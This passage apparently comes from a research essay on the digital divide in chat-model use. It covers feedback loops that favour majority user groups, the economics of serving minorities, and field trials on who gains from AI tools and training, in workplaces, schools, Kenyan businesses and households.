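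A system can come to favor one of two groups even if they start out equal in size. Suppose it must use one answer length for everybody. On a scale of length, group A prefers −1 (short) and group B prefers +1 (long). A user's error is the squared distance from their preferred length, and the share who stay is e^(−error). With equal numbers, the length with the lowest average error is 0, both groups have an error of 1, and 37% of each group stays. If chance raises B's share to 51%, that length becomes 0.02. B's error falls to 0.96 and A's rises to 1.04, so about 38% of B's members and 35% of A's stay. Even if equal numbers join from each group, B's lead then grows by about a tenth every period. Eventually almost all the data comes from B, and the system gives everybody long answers.

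More generally, Hashimoto and colleagues showed that an equal balance is unstable when helping one group hurts the other enough and people are quick enough to leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) likewise proves that departures caused by errors can lead to more departures. But if a chat model can give short answers to those who want them and long answers to others, helping one group need not hurt the other, and the balance can hold.

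### A worked example

In this invented example, group A starts with 600 users and group B with 200. Each group gains 100 new users per period, and every user supplies the same amount of data. Under the "sharp" rule, a group keeps 90% of its users each period if it supplies at least 40% of the data, but only 50% if it supplies less. B starts with 25% of the data, so it loses 100 users and gains 100 every period, staying at 200.

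| | A after 10 periods | B after 10 periods | A eventually | B eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp rule | 861 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Sharp rule, with both groups weighted equally | 861 | 721 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gentle rule | 423 | 284 | 333 | 333 |

Under the sharp rule, A grows towards 1,000, where the 10% who leave each period equal the 100 who join. B stays at 200, so a survey that counted users would show no change, although half of B's members give up every period and others replace them.

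If the developer gives both groups equal weight in training, each counts as half of the data, and both grow towards 1,000 users. A temporary recruitment drive could also be enough. If it doubled B to 400 users at the start, B would supply 40% of the data, keep 90% of its users and continue to grow without further help. With 390 users, B would shrink back towards 200.

Under the gentle rule, the share of a group's users who stay is 50% plus 0.4 times the group's share of the data. At first, A keeps 80% of its users and B keeps 60%. A shrinks, B grows, and both settle near 333 users, where each keeps 70%. The gap closes without intervention, even though the smaller group gets worse service until the two are equal. The final numbers are low because neither group is served well enough to keep 90% of its users.

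Whether the loop shuts a group out depends on how sharply service worsens as the group's share of the data falls. Hashimoto and colleagues estimated this relationship for a simple autocomplete system. They trained versions of it on tweets, with between 10% and 90% of the tweets in African American English. Then 1,000 online workers retyped tweets with the system's help and said whether they would keep using such a system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the number of users would change, because a live experiment over many periods would have cost too much. Since the researchers assigned the tweets, many of the workers may not have spoken the dialect themselves, and some who said they would stop using the system might not have stopped in practice.

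The same experiment tested a remedy. The developer can give extra weight to the examples the system handles worst and ignore those it already handles well, instead of minimising the average error. Among people retyping African American English tweets, this raised the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. It slightly lowered the share among those retyping standard English tweets. The developer doesn't need to know which group each user belongs to, which suits chat models because companies often don't know their users' backgrounds. But spam or deliberate sabotage can also get extra weight, because it can look like data from a badly served minority.

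### Whether badly served people leave chat models

The Copilot records are consistent with people leaving when the system works badly for them. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the most active users completed more of their tasks than the least active did, by 19 percentage points for summaries and 4 for looking up facts. This gap existed from users' first conversations, and individuals' completion rates rose by 2% at most over time, so practice alone doesn't explain it.

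The finding has other explanations. A language model judged whether each task was complete, and many of the "incomplete" conversations had no definite task, such as when a person wrote only "Hi". Someone with a clear job to do would complete more tasks and return more often, however good the model was. Hicke and Tomlinson did not study who stopped using Copilot or why.

They did find that people who joined later in 2024 used Copilot differently from those who had joined earlier. Over six months, simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%, mostly because of newcomers. The newcomers thus behaved more like existing heavy users. This could mean that Copilot attracted people it already suited, as the loop would lead us to expect, or that people had heard by then what chatbots are good for.

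### Building for large groups

A minority can get worse service even if nobody leaves and no model learns from its users, because products cost money to develop. The economist Joel Waldfogel studied this in American radio. If a station needs 1,000 listeners to cover its costs, a town with 5,000 rock fans and 800 gospel fans can support five rock stations but no gospel station. To get a station, the gospel fans need 200 more people who share their taste, so 10,000 more rock fans would not help them.

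Real markets follow this pattern. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) found across 246 local markets that a larger Black population brought more radio stations aimed at Black listeners, while a larger white population had no effect on the number of these stations or possibly reduced it. Newspapers can be worse for a minority because a single paper's coverage has to serve everybody. *Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?* (George and Waldfogel, 2000) found that Black and white readers each benefited their own group and either harmed the other or had no effect on it.

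Chat models have similar development costs, such as hiring people to write and rate answers in a language. OpenAI's newer tokenizer fits Waldfogel's account, because it greatly reduced the number of tokens needed for Hindi but not for Santali, which has far fewer speakers.

Waldfogel also noted, more hopefully, that gospel fans in small towns can together support an internet station even if no single town could. A chat model has a worldwide market, so people who care for a parent with dementia could form a very large group of customers. This helps speakers of a small language such as Dzongkha less, because they are few even worldwide.

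Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel also point out in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* that a minority getting less does not prove that the market is unfair to it. If a feature costs the same to build for 200 people as for 1,000, companies have a reason to build it for the 1,000 first. Someone who thinks everybody should have a usable chat model would need to argue for a subsidy or a public service, rather than rely on the claim that companies have miscalculated.

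The people who make a product also influence whom it serves. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed all American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely to focus on women's health than those from all-male teams, and the difference held across decades and research areas. If 10% of the men's patents concerned women's health, 13.5% of the women's would. The researchers attribute thousands of missing inventions partly to the shortage of female inventors.

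This supports Zhou and colleagues' worry that developers work on problems like their own, although patents are only an analogy for chat models. It also means collecting data from a wider range of users may not be enough, because somebody at the company still has to notice what the new data shows and decide to act on it.

### Reasons to expect a weak loop

A model can be good at tasks that its early users never asked for, because skills carry over between tasks. Reading a long contract, for example, requires much the same ability as reading a pension statement. Von Hippel's idea of lead users, whose needs others come to share, depends on this kind of overlap. But Seegmiller and Preum's mismatched models performed poorly, which supports Zhou and colleagues' doubts about untested abilities, at least for small models. The largest models may generalise much better.

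Developers also depend less on users' tastes when a computer can check the answer. The *CharacterFlywheel* paper notes that models built for practical tasks can learn from such checks, whereas its social models needed human judgements. Such checks weaken the loop most in mathematics and programming, which early adopters already used chat models for. It is harder for a program to check whether advice about a quarrelling family was good than whether code runs. Some of the tasks that non-adopters care about most are among the hardest to check automatically.

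Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, could fill some of the gaps. Without waiting for carers to sign up, a developer could have a model write thousands of conversations about arranging care for a parent. But if the model learned from early users what a helpful answer looks like, its invented carers may be satisfied with answers that real carers would find too long or too general. The developer would also have to think of the task.

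The best argument against expecting the loop is that it is bad for business. In the worked example, the company ends up with 1,200 users under the sharp rule and 2,000 under equal weighting. A company that looks ahead therefore has a strong reason to serve group B, provided that B's members would bring in more than they cost. The loop is a greater danger when a company judges each new version by its current users' ratings, because those ratings leave out the 800 people it could have gained.

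ChatGPT's history suggests that the loop had only a weak effect on the gap between men and women. Judging by first names, most early users were men, but women had caught up by mid-2025. If men's early conversations and ratings had made ChatGPT much worse for women, women would probably have remained a small minority, as group B does under the sharp rule. The early data may still have delayed women's adoption.

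Improvements based on early users' data are less likely to help groups whose needs overlap less with those of early users. Men and women in the same country share a language and ask for help with many of the same things, so improvements for one usually help the other. An improvement in English does less for someone who speaks only Hausa. If reliance on early users' data keeps any group out, it is most likely to be speakers of languages with little text online, because they depend most on data that only they can supply.

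## Who gains once people use chat models

Getting more people to use chat models narrows the third-level divide only if those who start with less gain at least as much as everyone else. Van Deursen and Helsper found that on the early internet, people of higher status got more out of being online. Survey answers suggest that AI is following the same pattern. Bailey reports that among Americans who have used AI, 53% of those earning more than $150,000 told the Census Bureau that it makes them more productive, compared with 30% of those earning under $25,000. But well-paid jobs may involve more writing and analysis, and people can misjudge their own productivity. Studies that measure results directly have more mixed findings.

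### When everyone does the same job

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers most comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) studied 5,172 agents, most in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. Over the autumn and winter of 2020–21, the company gradually gave some of them a tool built on GPT-3 that suggested replies. The economists compared agents who had the tool with those who did not have it yet.

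Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less skilled solved about 30% more. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no tool. The most skilled agents worked a little faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. Managers chose who got the tool first, which could have biased the findings, but a randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results.

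The levelling was partly due to how the tool's makers trained it. They used past customer chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers, so novices got from it much of what the best agents already knew. A novice who opens an ordinary chat model doesn't get her best colleagues' methods. The economists also had no data on wages, so they couldn't tell who kept the financial gain. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

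Employers select their staff, so people at the same firm tend to have similar schooling. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) avoided this by recruiting 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 instead of studying one firm's staff. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a degree, and the more educated group had completed more than half. Everyone received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

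Without the assistant, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the more educated group scored higher than about 71% of the less educated group. With the assistant, both groups did much better and the gap shrank by about three-quarters, to 0.14 standard deviations. The remaining gap may partly reflect how people used the assistant, since the more educated group wrote more detailed prompts.

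Everyone then answered questions about the problem without help. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had learned something, but they scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than more educated people who had used it. Among those who relied heavily on the assistant, people who put in little effort still wrote good replies, but they did worse on the later questions than people who had worked hard at the task themselves.

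### Learning with a chat model

AI can improve students' work without improving what they know. Students need to learn the material, whereas an employer may only need a good reply. This matters particularly in poorer countries, where Daepp and Slaughter found that schooling made up a larger share of chatbot use. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of trials, describes one at the Technical University of Munich in which programming students did a 90-minute exercise. Those with ChatGPT or an AI tutor scored higher on the exercise, but a supervised test without AI showed that they had learned no more than the others.

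A World Bank trial in Nigeria had a better result. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025) tested an after-school English programme for students of about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City. A lottery decided which interested students could take part. In the summer of 2024, participants worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, then powered by GPT-4, for up to twelve 90-minute sessions. Teachers supplied the first prompt for each session, instructing the model to act as a tutor instead of just giving answers, and then kept the pairs on task.

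Students who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English on a paper test at the end, and 0.21 higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year. Students at every level gained, but those with better earlier marks and those from better-off homes gained more, which widened both gaps. The better students also attended more sessions. For some of the poorest, the programme was one of their first chances to use a computer, which may have slowed them down.

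Girls started behind boys and gained more, which would narrow the gap. But De Simone and colleagues advise caution, because much of the difference in gains may come from a girls-only school with poor earlier results.

The trial does not isolate the effect of the chat model, because students who lost the lottery had no extra lessons. Up to 18 hours of supervised English practice might also have helped with any decent software or a textbook. Only 64% of lottery winners and 50% of losers took the final test. The gain remained after De Simone and colleagues allowed for this, but its exact size is uncertain.

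Skill at using chat models may be a better guide than income or earlier grades to who learns most with them. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, teach themselves about language models for three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. ChatGPT improved exam results on average, but the size of the gain depended on students' skill at getting useful answers from a model and checking them, not on their grades or earlier knowledge. Students with little of this skill gained little or even did worse.

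The students rated this skill themselves before the trial, so the measure may partly reflect confidence. However, Anand and Idan gave some of the beginners a simple list of the main topics and the order in which to study them, and this reduced the spread in results. Someone who doesn't know a subject may struggle to ask good questions about it, and with the list, the beginners could see what to ask about next.

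### Advice for Kenyan business owners

The clearest case of a chat model helping stronger business owners and harming weaker ones comes from Kenya. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 trial with 640 owners of small businesses such as farms, restaurants and internet cafés. Half of them, chosen at random, could send questions over WhatsApp to a version of GPT-4 set up as a Kenyan business adviser. According to Columbia Business School, the other half received training guides from the International Labour Organization.

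On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue or profit. Among owners whose businesses had been in the bottom half before the trial, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. In the top half, those with the adviser did about 15% better. The harm to weaker businesses and the difference between the two halves are more certain than the benefit to stronger ones. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, says only that high performers "may have benefited".

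The weaker owners used the adviser at least as much as the stronger ones, and their questions were at least as good. Both groups asked about similar things and got similar answers, which mixed general tips with ideas suited to the particular business. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which suggestions the owners followed. Weaker owners more often cut prices or spent more on advertising, while stronger ones picked ideas that suited their business. For example, one car-wash owner began selling cold sodas to waiting customers, and an internet café owner rented out gaming accessories.

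Cutting prices is riskier than it sounds. A trader who buys a shirt for 800 shillings and sells it for 1,000 makes 200. If she takes 10% off the price, she makes only 100 and has to sell twice as many shirts to earn the same profit.

Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners had better judgement. This fits the evidence, but the trial randomised access to the adviser, not judgement, so other explanations are possible. A struggling owner may have known that a generator would help more than a price cut but been unable to afford one. In that case, neither better judgement nor lessons in using AI would have helped her.

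### College applicants compete for the same places

Better writing does not necessarily bring a better outcome when people compete. If all the application essays improve, a university with a fixed number of places still can't admit more students. A support agent, however, can solve an extra problem without taking anything from her colleagues.

In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) studied 81,663 applications to a selective American university from 2020 to 2024. They used fee waivers, which require proof of financial need, as their measure of poverty. They estimated AI use from how closely an essay's wording resembled that of essays written by GPT-4o. In the 2023–24 cycle, the average estimate was 10.2% of the text for applicants with a waiver and 8.0% for the rest. Poorer applicants seem to have used AI slightly more, perhaps because they had no tutor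 or paid coach to help them.

Applicants whose essays had more estimated AI text were less likely to be admitted or waitlisted, even among those with similar grades and test scores. When an estimated 13% of the text was AI-written, the odds were 22% lower for poorer applicants and 11% lower for others.

The difference looks larger in these figures than it does in percentage points. In that cycle, 12.3% of poorer applicants and 26.3% of others succeeded. At those rates, the lower odds would reduce a poorer applicant's chance of success to about 9.8% and another applicant's to about 24.0%. Both drops are a little over two points, but the poorer applicant loses a fifth of their original chance, while the other loses less than a tenth.

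Lee and colleagues suspect that admissions staff judged AI-assisted essays more harshly when they came from poorer applicants. Earlier research describes readers who distrust a polished essay that does not seem to match the rest of an application. But Lee and colleagues did not observe anyone reading the essays. Poorer applicants who used AI also wrote shorter essays, which accounts for about a fifth to a quarter of the difference. Richer applicants may have had someone edit the AI's draft to match their own voice. Lee and colleagues also cannot establish from their estimates who used AI, since some people write like a chat model without help.

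### What American households did with their time

Wages and exam results don't capture many of the benefits of chat models. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) looked for these benefits in the browsing records of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. By the end of 2024, 16.3% of the households had used ChatGPT on a home computer. Use was higher in the high-income group (20.3%) than in the low-income group (13.3%), and higher among the youngest households (24.1%) than among the oldest (10.6%).

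Blank and colleagues describe a widening divide, and the income and age gaps did both grow in percentage points during 2024. The odds ratio, which allows for the shape of the adoption curve, fell from about 1.8 to 1.7 between high- and low-income households but rose from about 2.4 to 2.7 between the youngest and the oldest. By this measure, poorer households were catching up slightly while older ones were falling further behind.

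People mostly used ChatGPT around practical tasks. For example, they visited tax sites just before or after using it in tax season, and course sites when they were studying. To estimate ChatGPT's effects, the researchers scored each household by how much of its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was on sites whose functions ChatGPT could largely replace. Households with higher scores were more likely to start using it. The researchers used differences in the scores to separate ChatGPT's effects from those of events such as losing a job, which could change both browsing and the need for help.

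They estimate that adopting ChatGPT didn't change how much time people spent on productive sites but raised the leisure share of their browsing by about 30 percentage points. From this they infer that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. Stanford's *Younger, wealthier households are pulling ahead on AI’s benefits* describes this as people spending the time they saved on leisure.

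This interpretation requires an assumption, because time on productive sites did not fall. The extra leisure came from longer browsing overall. The researchers used an economic model to infer that people were getting more done in the same productive time, but they could not observe what anyone finished, or what people did offline or on their phones. Someone who switched from watching films on television to watching them on a laptop would also seem to have gained leisure.

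The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The main estimate implies that leisure browsing more than quadrupled, although ChatGPT accounted for only 0.4% of browsing time across all households at the end of 2024. Households that spent much of 2021 on education sites may also have changed their habits later for other reasons, such as a child finishing school. Blank and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of site each household visited, but this may not remove the problem entirely. The records are therefore better evidence of who started using ChatGPT than of how much it helped them.

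### Why the results point in different directions

Whether AI narrowed or widened a gap seems to depend on how much of the work was left to the person.

| Study | What people did | How researchers measured success | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Answered customers' questions | Problems solved with the tool | Less skilled agents |
| Cruces and colleagues | Solved one set business problem | A reply written with the tool | Less educated people |
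| De Simone and colleagues | Followed a school course | A test without the tool | Stronger and better-off students |
| Anand and Idan | Studied a subject on their own | An exam at the end | People better at questioning and checking |
| Otis and colleagues | Ran their own businesses | Revenue and profit | Owners already doing well |

Gaps narrowed in the two studies where someone else set the task and only the finished work mattered. A model helps weaker workers more because it can supply the clear writing or technical knowledge they lack. In Kenya, the owners had to decide what their businesses needed, which the adviser could not do for them.

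A set task does not even out the gains by itself, however. The Nigerian students followed a set course with a teacher in the room, and the stronger ones still gained more. They took the test without the model, so their scores depended on how much they had absorbed. The Argentine results fit this, since part of the education gap came back once people lost the assistant.

A chat model's advice can help or hurt a business owner, depending on how well she judges which suggestions to follow. Suppose each suggestion she follows either earns her $10 or costs her $10. If eight in ten are good, she gains $6 per suggestion on average. An owner who gets the same advice but picks only four good suggestions in ten loses $2 per suggestion, and the gap between the two grows with each suggestion they follow. If a coach helped the weaker owner raise her share of good choices to six in ten, she would gain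 $2 per suggestion. David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan trial, told Columbia Business School there is some evidence that human coaches can help in this way.

Support can therefore turn a loss into a gain, even if the gains remain unequal. The teachers in Nigeria and the topic list in Texas probably helped because they spared beginners decisions they find hard, such as what to ask first. Among the Italian users, those with training also tended to use chatbots more purposefully.

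Five studies that differ in country, model and outcome can't prove this explanation, and research on programmers only partly fits it. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with a total of 4,867 developers, in which an AI coding assistant helped less experienced developers more, but also a 2026 study of more than 160,000 developers that found gains mainly among the experienced. Programming ranges from fixing a small, well-defined fault to deciding how a whole system should work, so we can't tell from the job title alone how much judgement the work required.

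### When an agent does the whole task

Most of these studies tested GPT-4 or older models, chiefly as writers, tutors or advisers. People may need different skills to benefit from agents that carry out a task from start to finish. According to Bailey, managing agents takes clear writing, delegation and checking, which people with more education already tend to be better at, but agents could also give people something like a team of experts they could never have afforded.

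If the explanation above is right, both could happen, for different tasks. If Teresa, the hypothetical cleaner, wants to dispute her rent increase, an agent could find the rules, write the letter and send it. Her difficulty with formal English would no longer matter, so she would gain more than a tenant who already writes good letters. But she would still have to decide whether a dispute is worth the risk of annoying her landlord. A Kenyan shopkeeper whose agent can change her prices has less time to reconsider than one who has to relabel the shelves, so she could lose money sooner.

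Better models might reduce this danger by asking to see a shop's accounts before recommending a price cut. Otis and colleagues also suggest giving the tool more information about each business. But the weakest businesses may be the least likely to keep accounts.

### People who never start

None of these trials measures what happens to people who never use a chat model. The Argentine participants belonged to online survey panels and used a personal computer. In Nigeria, only 52% of eligible students asked to join. Most of the Kenyan owners had never used generative AI, so that trial is more relevant to non-users. But they had volunteered, and the researchers set up the adviser for them.

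A tool that helps less educated people most can still widen the gap if fewer of them use it. In Argentina, the assistant raised less educated people's scores by 1.24 standard deviations and more educated people's by 0.83. If 40% of the less educated and 75% of the more educated used such a tool for this kind of work, and users in each group gained as much as in the trial, the average gain, counting non-users, would be 0.50 for the less educated and 0.63 for the more educated. The gap between the groups would grow from 0.55 to 0.68. If everyone used the tool, the gap would shrink to 0.14.

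The gap will grow unless less educated people are at least two-thirds as likely to use the tool as more educated people. In the United States, the Census Bureau found that people who had not finished high school were less than half as likely to have used AI as people with a bachelor's degree. These groups differ more in schooling than the two in Argentina, so the shortfall from two-thirds may be smaller in Argentina.

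The calculation also assumes that non-users would gain as much as the trial participants did, which may not be true. In the American browsing records, 20% of the households whose earlier online activity best suited ChatGPT had used it by the end of 2024, compared with 12% of the households whose activity suited it least. The link held among households of similar income and age. Some people may therefore stay away because chat models are less useful to them. If so, persuading them to start would do less to close the gap than the trials suggest.

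## What happens when barriers other than cost are removed

If researchers remove one barrier and leave the others in place, the result shows how much that barrier mattered. The four views of non-use predict different results.

| View | If people get equal access | If they also get training or a better design | If nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models are hard to use or don't fit people's needs | Gaps mostly remain | Gaps shrink | Gaps remain |
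| Connection, devices and price decide | Gaps shrink a lot | Little further change | Gaps remain until incomes rise or prices fall |
| Gaps close as use spreads | Gaps close sooner | Gaps close sooner | Gaps close anyway |
| Many non-users have chosen not to use them | Gaps mostly remain | People know more, but many still decline | Gaps mostly remain |

Equal access alone cannot separate the first view from the last. That takes training or a redesign.

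### The same offer to men and women

Men and women in the same country mostly have the same networks and prices, so gaps in use between them are a useful first test of other barriers. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and found that women used generative AI less than men in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, women's odds of using it are 22% lower than men's, so if half of men used it, about 44% of women would.

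In each of two experiments in Kenya, researchers made men and women the same offer. *Are women missing out on AI*, an essay about this research, reports that women were 14% less likely than men to consult a business adviser on WhatsApp. When researchers offered 17,541 Facebook users the chance to try ChatGPT, women were 12% less likely to use it. In an early version of their paper, quoted by Charter, the researchers concluded that equal access "might help shrink the gender gap, but is unlikely to fully close it".

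The evidence that access shrinks the gap is weak. The essay reports a gap of 24.6% across earlier studies, about twice the gap in the experiments, but the earlier studies covered very different people, from American professionals to scientists around the world. The Kenyan participants were already on WhatsApp or Facebook, which may be why their gap was smaller.

Offering everyone the same service also does not quite give them equal access. CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, lists limited phone ownership and high data costs among the barriers Kenyan women face in getting digital farming advice. A woman who shares her husband's phone may get the same message as he does but have less chance to act on it.

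Otis and colleagues feared that the gender gap would reinforce itself because developers would learn too little from women. Women have since largely caught up in the United States and among ChatGPT's users. This fits the view that gaps close as use spreads, but employers may have helped close this one.

### Encouragement and training in Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed about 18,000 Danes in 11 occupations, including teaching, accounting and software development. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was still 12 points among coworkers who did similar tasks. They probably have similar computers and internet connections, so material access can explain little of the gap.

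Women and men expected ChatGPT to save them about the same amount of time. Some workers said it could halve the time a task took but did not plan to use it. Of these, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Women were more likely than men to mention training.

The economists then told a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their tasks. This changed the workers' beliefs for at least two weeks, but in that time they did not use ChatGPT any more than before. Either something other than a lack of information stood in their way, or they preferred to work without it.

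A second survey came closer to testing what removes the obstacle. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) asked roughly 25,000 workers in late 2024 what their employers did about chatbots.

| | Employer does not encourage use | Employer encourages use |
|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot for work | 47% | 83% |
| Use one every day | 8% | 21% |
| Men's lead over women in having used one | 12 points | 5 points |

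The gender gap was smaller still, at 3.6 points, where employers provided training. Encouragement also went with an age gap about 40% smaller.

Part of this narrowing comes from the shape of the adoption curve, since the odds ratio between men and women falls only from about 1.6 to 1.4 if half the workers are women. Encouragement alone may have widened the gap in frequent use, whereas training was associated with smaller gaps at every frequency of use. This is some of the best evidence that a lack of help keeps willing people from using chat models.

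However, employers were not randomly assigned to encourage chatbots, and a manager may do so because her staff already use them. Humlum and Vestergaard got similar results after adjusting for the employer's age, size and productivity and for the worker's tasks. These adjustments make some other explanations less likely, but they do not rule out the possibility that use led to encouragement.

The benefits were much smaller than the rise in use. Users estimated that chatbots saved them 2.8% of their working hours, or about one hour in a 37-hour week. Payroll records showed no effect on earnings or hours, and the data were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 1%. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, again found no effect. The time saved may still make jobs more pleasant or benefit employers, but judging these programmes by their number of users would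 greatly overstate their effect on workers' pay.

Rules can also be a barrier to using AI. *Are women missing out on AI* describes a Norwegian experiment in which students said whether they would use AI under different rules. When the rules allowed it, 87% of men and 83% of women intended to use it, compared with 67% and 46% under a ban. Lifting a ban could therefore increase women's use more than a cheaper account would, though the students were responding to a hypothetical situation.

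Training may help less where people object to the technology itself. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), a British study, found that women who worried about AI's effects on mental health, the environment, privacy or jobs used AI less. People with better digital skills used it more, but among young adults this link was stronger for men, so better skills did not come with a smaller gender gap. The study did not test training, and skilled young men may differ from other people in ways that a course would not reproduce.

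### Students who use a chatbot and go no further

Someone can count as an adopter and still use only a small part of what AI tools offer. For *Accessible, but Not Adopted*, Kim (2026) interviewed 55 American first-generation college students from low-income families. Fifteen gave long interviews at Harvard, and 40 gave short ones at Tufts and two public colleges in New York.

Kim distinguished four levels of use: chatting, using built-in extras such as research reports or image generation, directing a coding agent, and building a model into one's own program. Nearly all the students used chatbots, mostly for coursework. Two had tried coding agents, but Kim judged that nobody had made meaningful use of anything beyond chat.

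The students gave several reasons. Many outside computer science saw little value in AI for their careers. One sociology student thought it "more useful for careers that are tech oriented". Others doubted their ability, sometimes because they overestimated what the tools required. One said, "I don't understand all the maths behind AIs," though using a coding agent doesn't require that knowledge. Some did not know where to start among so many similar products, and few had friends or relatives who could show them.

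Money and time mattered as well. One student who tried a coding tool kept running into its usage limit. Another told the interviewer, "I gotta go work now. I don't have time to think about AI." These barriers can compound, since a student with two free hours a week loses more by starting in the wrong place.

The sample is small, comes from two cities and consists mainly of students in their first two years. Kim interviewed only three students from other backgrounds, too few to show whether richer students move further beyond chatbots. Staying with a chatbot may also be sensible, since a nursing student who gets clear explanations of her coursework may have no use for a program that writes software. Kim proposes showing students uses in their own field, explaining what skills a tool actually requires, teaching step by step and addressing costs, but has not tested these ideas.

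### What training achieves

Guidance on how to use a chat model has produced measurable gains. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomised trials with about 300 students at a selective Chilean university. All the students had free access to a study assistant that Gallegos had built on ChatGPT for their econometrics course.

Before the midterm exam, a random third of students got three emails encouraging them to try the assistant. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points from 51%, but grades hardly changed. Before the final exam, Gallegos emailed a new random half of students advice on using the assistant as a tutor, which was to ask it to reason step by step, have it set practice questions, and check its answers. The students who got this advice had grades 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others, and the share who passed the exam rose from about 65%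 to 77%.

The contrast between the trials is less certain than Gallegos implies by concluding that guidance matters more than adoption. The estimated effect on the midterm was 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.23, so the true effect could have been as large as the one on the final. The guidance emails also raised use by 11 points, and some of their advice, such as doing practice questions, could help a student who never opened the assistant.

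The second trial still shows that three emails can improve results. This fits the trial by Anand and Idan, in which a list of topics made beginners' results more even. But 95% of the Chilean students in the comparison group already used some AI tool for studying, and about three-quarters of the whole group had attended private schools. The trials are therefore better evidence about the second-level divide among users than about people who have never started using AI.

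Good training can also lead people to use a chat model less. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested two short lessons on asking ChatGPT about health. The participants were Australian adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT before. Those who watched an animation rated their intention to ask it riskier health questions at 2.42 out of 5, compared with 2.69 for those who saw a set of images. If the animation made people more careful, it worked, even though it would look like a failure if judged by the number of users. The trial measured intentions, not what people later did.

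Older people who have never used a chat model probably need more than an email. The closest evidence on what might help them comes from lessons in general digital skills. Kim and Maxwell (2025), in *Building Digital Literacy In The Older Adult North Nashville Community*, gave 40 low-income older adults a tablet and eight weeks of lessons, with weekly help from student nurses. The participants improved on 17 tasks. Because everyone got both the tablet and the lessons, the results cannot show which helped.

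Effects can also take time to appear. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults*, a review, describes an American trial that taught rural people aged 65 and over at home for three months. After six months, they used technology about as much as the comparison group, but their use then trended upward more than the comparison group's.

Some community groups already teach people in person to use chat models. Stone's *AI shifts the goalposts of digital inclusion* describes a group in South London that helps older people and carers try them, for example by writing a letter of complaint to a landlord. Participants called it a "real game changer". A group like this might suit Teresa, the hypothetical cleaner. But the account gives no measured results, and a good letter helps only if the landlord responds.

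### Voice, messaging apps and local languages

People can use a service on WhatsApp or an ordinary phone line without finding a new app, and they can use a voice service without typing. But easier access does not guarantee good results. The WhatsApp adviser that Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested produced no detectable average gain for Kenyan business owners, and the Nigerian pupils who gained from Copilot also had a teacher's help.

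In 2025, CGIAR and its partners developed a system for Kenyan farmers that runs on GPT-5 and adapts its advice to gender, language and culture. It could help reach women, who do most of the farm work in Kenya but are 15–25% less likely than men to get digital advice about the climate. Researchers need to check that the advice is accurate and suitable, but to measure the benefit they would also have to compare the harvests or incomes of farmers who could and could not use the system.

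The number of people who register for a service can be much larger than the number whose decisions it changes. Suppose 10,000 farmers register for a voice line, 3,000 call more than once and 600 change what they plant. The operator can truthfully report 10,000 users. But if half of the 600 would have made the same change on a neighbour's advice, the line influenced only 300 farms, and some of those may have had a worse harvest as a result.

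Local-language projects need the same distinction. Switching to Sarvam's model would make the hypothetical helpline in Odia far cheaper. That saving might determine whether anyone opens the helpline, but it does not show whether the helpline would solve callers' problems. An operator could find out by opening the line first in randomly chosen districts and, some months later, asking people in all districts how they had dealt with the same kinds of problem.

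### Designing with people who don't use chat models

Zhou and colleagues want developers to involve non-adopters before building a model, instead of teaching them to use it afterwards. They make three main proposals.

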